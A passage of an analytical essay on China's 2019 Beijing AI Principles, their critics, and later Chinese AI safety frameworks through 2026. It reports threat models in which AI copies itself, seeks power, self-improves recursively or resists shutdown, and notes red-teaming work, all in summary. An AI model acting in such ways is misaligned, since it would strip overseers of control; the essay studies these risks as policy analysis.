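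TechNode reported that the government ran two large monitoring programmes, Skynet and Sharp Eyes, and that researchers with state funding had published a paper in August 2018 on AI models that could identify a person's ethnicity. TechNode considered this worse than ordinary face recognition, which checks who someone is, because the purpose was to determine which group a person belonged to. It also reported that Alibaba brought its city-management system to Shanghai, with 1,100 face-recognition cameras, in May 2019, the month the principles were released. *The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2020) reports that the authorities in Xinjiang also tracked Uyghurs through mobile phone applications.

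BAAI had its own connection with this industry. ChinAI lists Megvii, a company known for face recognition, among the institute's supporters. This makes it harder to treat BAAI as wholly separate from the businesses critics had in mind, though it does not show that Megvii influenced the principles.

TechNode argued that the drafters had a good track record and probably meant what they wrote. It still found the principles hard to take seriously, given how China was using AI. Both judgements can be right, because a researcher can sincerely want AI to respect privacy but have no influence over a police force that violates it.

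Arcesati's 2021 study for MERICS, *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, reached a similar conclusion and explained it more fully. It found that genuine concern about AI ethics existed alongside mass surveillance and ethnic profiling, and argued that China's leaders saw no contradiction because they rank national security and social stability above personal privacy and individual rights. On this view, the state can use AI against people it regards as a terrorist threat while trying to prevent AI from harming the majority.

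Jeffrey Ding, who led research on China at the Center for the Governance of AI in Oxford, gave another reply in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *China's AI Superpower Dream with Jeffrey Ding* (August 2019). He warned against discussing China as if only China had these problems, since American companies and security agencies also violate privacy on a large scale. This is a fair answer to anyone who assumes that Western governments behave much better, but it doesn't reconcile the surveillance in Xinjiang with the principles, which apply to all AI, whoever uses it.

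More usefully, Ding said that "privacy" in Chinese discussions often refers to keeping financial and consumer data safe from thieves and companies, and less often to protection from the government. Roberts and colleagues found the same division in the rules. China's 2018 standard for personal information was in some respects broader than European law, but it had exemptions for security, health and "significant public interests". The courts could not stop the government from interpreting these exemptions generously.

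MERICS describes a case in which a visitor sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou in 2019 for introducing face recognition at its entrance, and won. But a resident who objected to police cameras on the street outside would have had a much weaker case, because the rules that restrict companies leave the government almost free to collect data for public security.

The principles say that AI should "sufficiently" respect privacy. A Chinese company could protect its customers' data from hackers, give the same data to the police on request, and believe it had followed this principle. MIT Technology Review was right to notice that the drafters discussed privacy, but their use of the word alone does not show that they meant protection from the state.

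Because of the surveillance objection, the principles cannot be used as evidence that the Chinese state had become more restrained. The objection has much less bearing on the fifteenth principle, since a government that spies on its citizens can also fear a machine it cannot control. If anything, a government that puts control first has an additional reason for that fear.

### Vagueness and enforcement

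Other critics objected that the principles were too general to change anyone's behaviour. TechNode called them one more list of "feel-good sentiments" and quoted Chris Byrd, a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, on the need to start on the details. Hannover Messe's *China develops ethical guidelines for AI use* said the text broadly agrees with Western values but is so general that people can interpret it in quite different ways. The two meanings of privacy are an example.

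Ding said that statements of this kind are ineffective unless somebody enforces them or commits resources. He gave three examples: money for research on the issues, technical meetings between researchers, and unofficial diplomacy, which is called "track 2" when only private experts take part and "track 1.5" when officials join them. None of these requires a law or a court, so BAAI and its partners could have started on all of them in 2019. Funding research is also close to what the fifteenth principle encourages.

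He applied the same standard to American companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which he said publish ethical positions but pursue profit behind the scenes. He expected the same of Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba. *From What to How* defines "ethics bluewashing", its term for the worst cases, as making misleading claims or taking superficial measures to look more ethical than one is. The paper also cites a survey in which 79 per cent of technology workers wanted practical resources to help them with ethical questions, so the shortage of usable guidance was not limited to China.

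MERICS agreed that the gap between principles and practice exists everywhere, but judged it particularly wide in China, where the Communist Party treats AI as a way to achieve its own vision of government. Companies have a further difficulty because the government that asks them to behave ethically is often also a major customer. Megvii went further than most by creating an ethics committee, with a whistleblower procedure, to oversee its principles. But one of the committee's listed foreign members said he had never joined it, and MERICS could not tell whether the committee had changed anything.

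*Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics*, the 2019 survey, criticised the Chinese lists for lacking legal enforcement, but its introduction defends vagueness. It argues that AI ethics works best when it avoids strong claims about right and wrong, because people who feel constrained by outsiders tend to do what they were told not to do. Its second condition is that ethicists should work close to the engineers and companies they hope to influence.

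The Beijing AI Principles easily meet the first condition. They partly meet the second, because the drafters worked at a research institute and several endorsers employed the researchers who would have to apply the text. But this argument neglects that a laboratory can ignore a principle worded so mildly that there is nothing to rebel against. Mild principles could work if colleagues kept raising them in everyday decisions, such as whether to accept a contract for ethnic profiling, but there is no evidence that this happened with the Beijing text.

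TechNode gave a different reason to welcome the principles, whatever their faults. It argued that norms for AI, like those for carbon emissions, can't be effective without China. BAAI had invited foreigners to discuss AI with Chinese researchers and entrepreneurs by publishing in English, and TechNode thought foreigners should be eager to accept.

TechNode's comparison with climate agreements is persuasive about the need to include China. Ding ranked China second only to the United States in AI capability in 2019, so an agreement without China would have left out one of the two most important developers. The comparison is weaker on verification. A country that joins a climate agreement can report its carbon emissions, and others can check the figure. An institute that endorses "Do Good" reports no such figure, so outsiders cannot measure whether it has kept its word. TechNode's argument is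 a good reason for foreign researchers to talk to BAAI, but a shared norm would still have needed something that both sides could check.

### Agreement or difference?

Academic writers used the principles to support larger claims about China. *From What to How*, whose lead author is Jessica Morley of the Oxford Internet Institute, makes the strongest case that researchers, companies and governments were converging on a common view of what ethical machine learning should achieve. It cites the Beijing text as surprising evidence that this agreement was "no longer limited to Europe and the Western world", and finds all fifteen principles, read in full, remarkably similar to the common framework.

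The paper's comparison covers far fewer than fifteen principles. Morley and her colleagues compare five documents in a table under five headings: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy, justice and explicability (being able to understand a system and hold someone accountable for it). The Beijing column is labelled as covering only research and development. They place "Do Good" under beneficence, "Be Responsible" and "Control Risks" under non-maleficence, "For Humanity" under autonomy, "Be Diverse and Inclusive" under justice, and "Be Ethical" under both justice and explicability.

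The table covers six of the fifteen principles. It omits "Open and Share", all three principles on use and all five on governance, including the one on long-term planning. The label makes this clear to a careful reader, so the table itself is not misleading. But it only partly supports the claim about the full text, and someone who read only the table would not learn that the principles mention a malicious AI race, employment or superintelligence.

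The headings also make agreement easy to find. They come from earlier work by Luciano Floridi, one of the paper's authors, and are broad enough to fit almost any list of good intentions. The framework's autonomy heading, for example, concerns people's ability to make their own decisions, while the Beijing text only lists "freedom, autonomy" among the things AI should respect. A stricter test would have compared what each document requires when a person's choice conflicts with a public goal.

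A further problem, which the paper does not discuss, is that Zeng had compared 27 other lists only months before he led the drafting of the Beijing text. Its resemblance to them is therefore not independent evidence that Chinese thinkers had arrived at the same values. It is still evidence of a kind of agreement, because a drafter who adopts a foreign principle has to accept it and persuade Tsinghua University to endorse it. But agreement about what belongs on a list is easier to reach than agreement about what to do.

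Morley and her colleagues themselves called the consensus "fragile". They noted that the lists have gaps and use different terms, so readers cannot be sure the terms mean the same thing. Because the principles have no legal basis, a country or company could drop them for a more convenient set at any time.

Gal used the same text as evidence that China had a distinctive approach. Gal accepts that the contents closely match existing international principles, but treats "Optimizing Symbiosis" as distinctively Chinese. A single phrase is weak evidence for a distinctive approach. The argument is stronger for the National Governance Principles, which refer directly to harmony between humans and machines. It would be stronger still for Zeng's own Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles, where that idea shapes the whole list.

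Roberts and colleagues took a position between the two. Their paper, which Morley and Floridi also co-wrote, described "some similarity" between Chinese principles and those of richer Western countries, rather than the "remarkable similarity" of 2019. They predict that the results will probably differ significantly because China's institutions and culture are different. They expect Chinese principles to give more weight to social responsibility and the community, and less to individual rights.

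The Beijing text's wording does not fit that prediction very well, because it names privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights together. The paper's examples of practice fit much better. WeDoctor, a health company backed by Tencent, offered free medical check-ups to people in rural areas under agreements with local governments. The results were uploaded automatically, linked to each person's identification number, and used to train the company's AI products, without individual consent. This is hard to reconcile with the Beijing principle on informed consent, though a doctor could defend it as a benefit to rural patients, who often have poor access to care. Tencent itself belonged to the alliance that endorsed the principles.

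MERICS instead examined who shapes Chinese AI policy. It calls the Beijing AI Principles a "key document" and cites them with the National Governance Principles and the Joint Pledge to show that universities, companies and research institutes all take part in a debate that the party-state oversees. This is a sound use of the text, as long as one doesn't exaggerate what the companies did. MERICS also warns that the reference to human rights in the National Governance Principles does not imply support for liberal democratic values. The same caution applies to "rights" in BAAI's list.

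The claims of agreement and difference conflict less than they seem to, because *From What to How* compares the wording of principles, while Roberts and colleagues and MERICS focus mainly on the institutions that would apply them. A European and a Chinese hospital could display the same sentence about consent and treat their patients' data quite differently. Foreign readers can therefore cite the Beijing text as evidence that Chinese and Western drafters considered many of the same topics important, but they need evidence from courts, companies and ministries to draw conclusions about conduct.

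### How readers reported the fifteenth principle

Most of these writers had no reason to look for a clause on AGI, and their accounts of it vary widely.

| Source | Main use of the principles | Account of the fifteenth principle |
|---|---|---|
| TechNode | Mixed verdict on Chinese AI ethics | Acknowledges the risks of AGI and superintelligence |
| Packt Hub | News summary | Research that "will make AI always beneficial" |
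| *From What to How* | Agreement between China and the West | Left out of the comparison |
| *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* | Survey of several countries and regions | Continuous "preventive and forecasting policy" |
| Future of Life Institute | Values shared by China and the United States | Left out of the summary |
| Gal | A distinctive Chinese approach | Long-term planning, with no mention of AGI |
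| Roberts and colleagues | The Chinese debate on AI ethics | Foresight about "future threats" |
| MERICS | The variety of people who shape policy | Left out of the description |

TechNode's version is brief but accurate. The two versions that differ most from the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* both make the clause stronger. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* replaces research with policy-making. Packt Hub retains research but turns the hope that it will keep AI beneficial into a prediction.

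Such errors matter because later writers may rely on a summary instead of the original. Someone who knew only the survey's version could wrongly report that leading Chinese institutions had called for a standing policy on superintelligence in 2019.

The omissions are easier to excuse. *From What to How* covers only machine learning, and none of its five headings obviously fits the risks of a technology that does not yet exist. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* also covers only narrow AI, meaning systems built for a particular task, so its mention of the clause is a little surprising.

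The Future of Life Institute's podcast is the most revealing case, because its subject was the alignment of advanced AI and the institute had published the Asilomar principles. The host, Lucas Perry, summarised the Beijing AI Principles at some length, including privacy, safety, openness and the malicious AI race, but left out the fifteenth principle. Later he asked Ding how seriously people in China took superintelligence. Ding mentioned a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who thought about the long-term risks of AI, and Zhi-Hua Zhou, a computer scientist at Nanjing University who had argued that researchers should not even touch what he called strong AI. Neither Perry nor Ding mentioned the clause, although it addressed the question directly and they had discussed the document less than an hour earlier.

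Ding's examples were in some ways better evidence than the clause. Zhou had argued in an influential outlet of China's main computing society that some research should not happen, and the clause takes no such position. But Zhou spoke only for himself, while two leading universities and two state research institutes endorsed the clause. Together, the essay and the clause would have made a more convincing answer than either did alone, because they show that a prominent scientist was worried and that major institutions considered the subject respectable.

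Ding also thought China probably had no equivalent of the Future of Life Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute, but he allowed that foreigners might not have looked hard enough. He said he had changed his own mind considerably after finding Zhou's essay, which nobody in his circle had noticed. Foreign observers' silence about the fifteenth principle supports his suspicion that they hadn't looked hard enough, since the clause was freely available in English.

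In the clause, BAAI and its partners publicly professed to care about the dangers of very advanced AI in 2019. People who work on AI safety can therefore cite it against the claim that no major Chinese group even professed such concern. The clause does not show that BAAI and its partners expected a catastrophe, that they thought human extinction was possible, or that the government shared their concern.

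### MIRI's 2026 memo

By 2026, such writers had many other sources to choose from. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American non-profit that argues for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements by Chinese officials and prominent scientists to show that China is willing to coordinate on AI. Neither the July version nor the 13 October update mentions the Beijing AI Principles.

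Zeng, however, is one of the people the memo quotes most. An earlier version, which MIRI published in April, already noted that he had signed two open letters in 2023, one calling for a pause in giant AI experiments and the other a short statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Later versions also quote his July 2023 briefing to the United Nations Security Council, where he said that AI poses a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. At a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, he said that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe.

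MIRI probably preferred these statements because the 2019 clause mentions neither extinction nor catastrophe, and because MIRI could quote people with far more authority than BAAI. They included Xi Jinping, who spoke in July 2026 of the need to "forestall loss of control". Adding a research institute's list from seven years earlier was unlikely to persuade readers whom Xi's words had not.

But the omission leaves a gap in the memo's argument. MIRI writes that China has signalled its willingness to engage since at least 2017, and cites the State Council's AI plan of that year. Every other dated statement in the memo is from 2023 or later. A sceptic could conclude that China became interested in the dangers of advanced AI only after ChatGPT made the subject fashionable, or that officials adopted the language because foreign governments had started to use it.

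The Beijing AI Principles would be a good reply to that sceptic. They name AGI and superintelligence, call for cooperation to avoid a malicious race, and predate ChatGPT by more than three years. They are not a government statement, but the memo also includes scientists speaking for themselves, so a text that Zeng led and major institutions endorsed would fit its criteria. They are better early evidence on AGI than the 2017 plan, whose stated concerns were mostly immediate.

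MIRI's selection also makes Zeng look more uniformly pessimistic than he has been. In one passage, from a March 2024 interview, he says that a superintelligence would see humans as humans see ants, and that "many people believe" it would compete with people for resources and might endanger their survival. In the second part he reports a common belief without clearly adopting it. *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI*, which Zeng co-wrote a year earlier, was fairly hopeful about superintelligence. He may have become more worried since then, as his remarks in April 2026 suggest. He may also believe both that people and superintelligent machines could live together well and that nobody yet knows how to bring this about.

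## Did later Chinese government documents keep the concern with advanced AI?

MIRI's memo cites no dated Chinese statement between 2017 and 2023, but the science ministry's expert committee addressed the risks of more advanced AI in June 2019. Two years later, the same committee issued a longer document that left out future AI and instead called for AI to always stay under human control. Official texts have repeated that call since. By September 2026, a Chinese standards body was warning that AI might improve itself faster than people could follow, and the foreign ministry was criticising calls for a slowdown.

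### The National Governance Principles of June 2019

The committee published the National Governance Principles on 17 June 2019, 23 days after BAAI released the Beijing AI Principles. New America names all seven members. Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University, chaired the committee. The other academics were Yi Zeng, Huang Tiejun, Li Renhan of Shanghai University and Gao Qiqi of the East China University of Political Science and Law. Zhou Bowen came from the online retailer JD.com and Yin Qi from the face-recognition firm Megvii.

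The eighth and last principle, "Agile Governance", is mostly about finding and fixing problems promptly as the technology changes. Its final sentence resembles BAAI's long-term planning clause. The table compares that clause with the final sentence's Chinese original, the official English version on the Chinese Academy of Sciences website, and the DigiChina translation published by New America.

| Text | What to study | Strength | Goal |
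|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing AI Principles | Potential risks of augmented intelligence, AGI and superintelligence | "encouraged" | AI "always" beneficial "to society and nature" |
| National, Chinese | 未来更高级人工智能的潜在风险 (potential risks of future, more advanced AI) | A plain instruction, under a preamble with "should" (应) | AI always develops in a direction that benefits humanity (人类) |
| National, official English | "potential risks of higher level of AI in the future" | "required" | AI "always" beneficial "for human society" |
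| National, DigiChina | "potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI" | "Continue to research and anticipate" | AI always moves in a direction "beneficial to society" |

In the Chinese, "future" describes the AI. DigiChina's translation applies it to the risks, which makes the sentence sound more ordinary, since "increasingly advanced AI" could mean slightly better versions of existing products. The official English translation is closer to the Chinese on this point, but its "required" is firmer than anything in the original. All three versions of the national sentence are firmer than BAAI's clause, which only calls for encouraging the research.

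The committee used a less precise term, "more advanced" AI. The term includes AGI and superintelligence, but an official who thought both were science fiction could approve the sentence without admitting that either was possible. The committee also left out "strategic designs" and asked for 预判, meaning anticipation or foresight. No member has explained these choices.

### Did BAAI's clause influence the national text?

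Zeng and Huang sat on the committee, so the two texts are probably connected, but their membership doesn't show which text the wording came from. Zeng may have been working on both that spring, and could have copied a phrase from either into the other. He could also have taken both sentences from his LAIP study of December 2018, which recommended preparing for the "potential risks" of AGI. That is the simplest explanation, because the study came before both texts.

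Someone else may have proposed the national sentence. The committee gathered suggestions online, held repeated expert discussions and consulted outside parties. New America notes that the investor Kai-Fu Lee reportedly sent written recommendations to the committee's first meeting. Huang, too, was comfortable with language of this kind. *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020) begins from the "long-term goal of keeping AI beneficial to human society". A dated draft or meeting minutes could show who proposed the sentence, but neither is public.

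Chairman Xue's public remarks suggest that future AI was a minor concern. When the principles came out, he told China Daily they were needed because of concerns about data privacy, machine ethics, safety and misuse such as deepfake videos. A year later, he said that more companies had written internal policies based on the principles, and urged firms to do more about user privacy (Dou, 2020, *China's AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee's Head Says*).

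The sentence shows that in 2019 a committee answering to a ministry was willing to ask for research on the risks of future AI, which BAAI's clause could not show because no state authority had adopted it.

### The Ethical Norms of September 2021

The committee's next major text, the Ethical Norms, came out on 25 September 2021 and has 25 articles. In the preface, the committee describes the norms as a more detailed implementation of the 2019 National Governance Principles, but they omit the earlier text's sentence on future AI.

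Two articles come close to this concern. Article 5 keeps the title "agile governance" but says managers should recognise AI's potential and limits, and not chase quick results. Under article 8, they should strengthen their assessment of the "potential risks" (潜在风险) of AI development, monitor risks systematically and set up early warnings. A regulator could satisfy article 8 by tracking complaints about loan-approval software that banks already use, without considering systems that don't yet exist.

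Article 3 includes a new demand that people be free to refuse an AI service, and to leave an interaction with AI or halt a system at any time, so that AI is "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下). Both 2019 lists had called for controllable AI, but in less absolute terms.

A right to halt a system, like the general safety rules of the OECD and Google, applies only once the system exists, and it is of little use if the system can stop people from exercising it. An AGI that resisted shutdown would violate article 3, but the article makes no one responsible for working out in advance how to prevent this.

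The committee referred to public concern about privacy, bias, discrimination and fairness, which were all problems of existing products. It also asked people neither to underestimate nor to exaggerate ethical risks, and some members may have thought that talk of superintelligence exaggerated them. Large language models can't explain the change, because ChatGPT appeared 14 months later.

Zeng was probably still a member, since BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*, a page listing his appointments, gives 2019 as the start of his membership and no end date. If he was, his interest in the subject was not enough to keep the sentence in, which is a reason to be cautious about crediting him with adding it.

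### The Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023

In October 2023, Xi Jinping proposed the *Global AI Governance Initiative* to other governments. The text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs refers to "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges" from AI. It calls for AI always to develop in a way "beneficial to human civilization", and for research and development bodies to ensure that AI "always remains under human control".

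The Initiative keeps the 2019 goal and the 2021 demand for control, but not the request for research on more advanced AI. It comes closest with a call to "pay close attention to technological advancements" and a proposal for tests graded by level of risk. It mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The "unpredictable" risks it refers to could include those of a superintelligence, but also more ordinary ones, such as a chatbot inventing legal cases.

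The phrase about human control is almost identical to the one in the Ethical Norms, and "agile governance" also reappears. The diplomats probably used wording that other officials had already approved, though the Initiative doesn't cite an earlier text. The hope that AI will "always" be beneficial is too common to trace to BAAI.

The timing suggests a separate cause. ChatGPT had been public for eleven months when the Initiative came out, and the text opens with the "fast development of AI around the globe". Much of the rest has no counterpart in the 2019 lists. China objected to "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI and to the disruption of supply chains, and wanted developing countries to have more say. Rivalry with the United States explains those passages better than worry about AGI does.

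### Loss of control in the safety frameworks

The concern returned in a much more specific form in September 2024, in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0*. TC260 is China's national standards committee for cybersecurity and works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The committee presented the framework as a way to implement the 2023 Initiative.

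According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, TC260's framework was the first in China to explicitly describe a future loss of control. TC260 said it could not rule out that AI might obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. BAAI's clause had named AGI and superintelligence but described no such danger. IEEE's 2016 chapter had already included the idea that AI might seek resources, so TC260 did not need a Chinese source for it.

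TC260 published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 15 September 2025. The new version says that loss of control could begin with a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in AI's intelligence, and it adds a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An appendix calls for ultimate human control and for AI whose values match people's. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, read this version as a sign of growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

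Commentaries on the regulator's website went further. One, reported by China Daily, described the framework as protecting national security, social stability and "the long-term survival of humanity". Another, quoted by Reuters, referred to AI "breaking loose". Experts wrote these commentaries, so they are weaker evidence of official policy than the framework itself. But the regulator still published a concern about human survival, which the 2019 drafters had avoided.

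CAICT, a government think tank, gave loss of control over AGI only "medium-low" priority in a report described by the newsletter AI Safety in China. The report ranks risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. CAICT judged that the harm from losing control would be very severe but was unlikely soon, and recommended long-term monitoring. It gave data leaks from chatbots medium priority, because they are likely but do limited damage. The ranking depends on how much weight severity gets. Under the Asilomar standard of expected impact, even a small chance of losing control of AGI might well rank above chatbot data leaks.

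TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* followed on 14 September 2026. In the preface, the committee says that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own progress through "recursive" self-improvement. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the technology's pace and direction will exceed human foresight and control. The European experts of 2018, by contrast, had treated self-improving AI as a remote possibility.

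All three versions are guidance. In an interview for CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, called version 3.0 a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies, even though it isn't compulsory. China does have binding rules for AI services open to the public. These services must pass a government security review and register before launch, according to Martin (2026) in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*.

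Officials have also written more detailed guidelines for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Reuters reports that officials issued the guidelines in May 2026 and asked developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and leave the final decision with the user. They are more practical than anything in the 2019 lists, since a company could already apply them to an agent that deletes the wrong files, but they deal with a much smaller danger than superintelligence.

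### Where the wording came from

These documents usually cite the earlier ones they build on, so some of the links between them are easy to trace.

| Text | Earlier texts named as its basis | Future AI | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Governance Principles (2019) | None | Research and foresight on risks of "more advanced" AI | AI should be "controllable" |
| Ethical Norms (2021) | 2017 plan; National Governance Principles | Not mentioned | "Always" |
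| Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) | None | Not mentioned separately | "Always" |
| Frameworks 1.0 to 3.0 (2024–2026) | 2023 Initiative; earlier versions | Scenarios of AI escaping control | A governance principle from 2.0 onwards |

The connection between the Beijing AI Principles and later government documents breaks between 2021 and 2023. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the release notice for the newest framework, traces the series back only to the 2023 Initiative. None of the issuers names the Beijing AI Principles as a basis for its text. The work had also moved from the science ministry's committee, where Zeng and Huang sat, to a standards body under the internet regulator.

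Changes in the technology explain the frameworks better than BAAI's clause does. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* attributes version 2.0 to unexpectedly fast progress, as language models turned into agents, small open-source models became easy to obtain and brain–computer interfaces drew closer. Wen gave a similar reason for version 3.0, saying that since late 2025 AI had moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, so its mistakes could affect the physical world. Regulators facing such systems would probably have started to worry about control even without BAAI's clause.

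### The state's own pursuit of AGI

While officials wrote about the risks, other parts of the Chinese state were paying people to build AGI. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, an analysis for the American think tank Jamestown Foundation, Johnson (2025) argues that AGI has become an explicit goal of national policy.

The best evidence comes from local governments. In 2020 the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence opened with backing from the city government and the science ministry, which had also backed BAAI. Its partners included Peking and Tsinghua universities, which had both endorsed the call for research on AGI's risks a year earlier. In May 2023 the city published measures to promote AGI that covered shared computing power, open training data, evaluation platforms and "new paths" to AGI through robots and brain-inspired systems. Anhui province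 adopted a three-year plan for general AI, and Shanghai launched a programme with five subfields in April 2025.

Johnson's case is weaker for the central government. He concedes that Xi's 2018 speech to the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, did not use the term, and he calls the Politburo's 2025 session on AI a "tacit endorsement". The State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025 sets milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035, but the passages he quotes are about agents, scientific models and the spread of AI through industry. Some of the difficulty is linguistic, because 通用 means "general" both in 通用人工智能 (AGI) and in 通用大模型, a general-purpose model like the kind behind an ordinary chatbot. When the industry ministry plans for general-purpose models, it isn't necessarily aiming for a machine that can do everything people can.

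Other observers think that China mainly wants useful applications, and the AI+ plan fits that reading at least as well. Johnson replies that the state pursues applications and frontier research together, since applications bring in money and public support while research keeps AGI within reach. This is plausible, but it makes his thesis hard to test, because almost any spending on AI would count as evidence for it. It is safer to conclude that the science ministry and several local governments explicitly supported work towards AGI, and that the central leadership did nothing to discourage them.

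None of this breaches BAAI's clause, which puts no limit on building AGI.

### The positions of 2026

In a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi (2026, *Full text*) said governments should set up laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", a phrase also used in the 2021 norms. He said they should also seize a "rare, historic opportunity" to develop AI, which he compared to a horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability". He also asked how people are to get along with "thinking machines". TC260 included this question and three others from the speech in the preface to version 3.0 of its framework, so the speech influenced the framework more directly than any list of principles from 2019 did.

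The disagreement over speed became public in September. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called on AI companies to make their models more capable at a slower rate. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed.

The next day China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article on the dangers of AI in the internet regulator's journal. According to Martin, Chen named six risks: threats to political security, cyberattacks, espionage and data leaks, foreign technology controls, the use of algorithms in social governance, and military applications. Loss of control was not among them. Chen mainly feared what foreign governments and other hostile groups might do with AI, and he cited two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new level of cyber capability. His article is therefore good evidence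 that the security ministry takes advanced AI seriously, but not that it is concerned about superintelligence.

Chen wanted innovation as "the primary driving force, and security as the baseline requirement", as translated in Cowhig's *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026). He did not propose slowing down. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he also asked for a platform to monitor AI risks, faster work on specific laws, and more research on major issues such as trends in AI development. The request for research comes closest to the committee's 2019 sentence, but it doesn't single out more advanced AI.

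On Monday 14 September, the day TC260 released version 3.0 of its framework, a reporter asked the foreign ministry about the American appeals to slow AI development. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and called for "open and inclusive development", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, took this as a dismissal of the appeals. Guo did not discuss whether AI could escape control or whether China would slow down if others did, so the remark leaves some room for negotiation. But TC260's framework calls promoting innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) of AI safety governance.

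A government can warn about losing control of AI and refuse to slow its development without contradicting itself, if it expects its methods of control to keep up. TC260 raised doubts about that expectation when it asked whether AI's progress might exceed human foresight and control.

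## Was the research on general and superintelligent AI carried out?

Chinese researchers studied the risks of AGI and superintelligence after 2019, but BAAI did little of this research itself. Its dean, Huang Tiejun, co-wrote an early paper on AGI safety in 2021. Yi Zeng, who led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles, made the subject a large part of his career. China's counterparts to the British and American AI safety institutes began to appear only in 2024.

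### BAAI's next list

Zeng's next set of principles with BAAI was *Artificial Intelligence for Children* (2020). Carnegie Council's short profile, *Yi Zeng*, credits him with leading both this text and the 2019 principles. The 2020 text lists 15 endorsers, including all five organisations named in 2019 or institutes within them. This time companies endorsed in their own names, among them Xiaomi, Megvii and the education company TAL.

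The children's principles are more definite about research than the long-term planning clause. They call for studies that follow the effects of AI on children over many years, and for periodic assessments. They also call for AI for children to meet higher standards of reliability and control, because its effects on children's minds and behaviour were still unclear. But they do not mention AGI or superintelligence, and long-term studies of children would reveal very little about how to control a machine more intelligent than its makers.

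Two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had endorsed the clause, but in August 2020 Wang Yanyu, a scholar at the academy, still called AI risk research an area in urgent need of development (*人工智能风险研究*, 2020). Wang argued that existing governance could hardly contain future dangers such as strong AI (a common Chinese term for AGI), because ethical constraints fail, companies regulate themselves poorly, and innovators recognise no forbidden areas.

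### Building large models and studying their risks

BAAI was among the first organisations in China to develop large language models. Its Wu Dao models (2021) attracted attention for following closely behind OpenAI's GPT-2, according to Logogram's essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI*.

There is a good argument for building such systems and studying their risks in the same place. A laboratory with its own model can examine the model's internal workings, retrain it and check whether a safeguard still holds, whereas outsiders can often only send the model questions. Research on AGI also tends to remain speculative without capable models to test.

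But the two activities compete for researchers and computing power, and a laboratory has more to gain from announcing that its model is powerful than that it is dangerous. Each advance may also bring AGI closer and push rivals to hurry. The arrangement therefore makes sense only if the laboratory spends enough on risk to offset the danger it adds.

BAAI does not seem to have spent that much. Logogram judges that it "has not been a major producer of AI safety and security research". In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) are a little more favourable. They list BAAI among the Chinese institutions that have done substantial work on safety evaluations, though they say the quality is sometimes unclear. They also report that Singapore worked with BAAI on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

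Like Zeng, Huang signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. But in a 2025 interview he said the right response to risk was to build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear because it was too sharp. He has also called for spending as much on the risks of AI as on its development, though he doubted that this was realistic. He was better placed than almost anyone to try it at BAAI, which he ran for years and later chaired.

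### The AGI safety paper of 2021

In June 2021, Huang and Gao Wen published a paper on AGI safety with five co-authors. The paper, *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2021), argues that the risks have three sources.

- *Models that nobody can interpret.* If a medical system does not reveal which factors led to a diagnosis, doctors can judge its reliability only from statistics on its past results.
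- *Unreliable algorithms and hardware.* The paper's example is a European rocket that failed because a number had more digits than the hardware could handle. AGI could contain similar mistakes.
- *Autonomous consciousness that people cannot control.* An AGI might design its own rules for improving itself, apply them repeatedly and move far beyond human understanding.

They then propose to assess an AGI by its capability, motive and behaviour. For capability, they borrow the roboticist Hans Moravec's image of a landscape of tasks, where the highest peaks are the tasks hardest for computers and the water rises as computers master more of them. The critical point comes when the water reaches AI design, because computers could then take over AI research from people.

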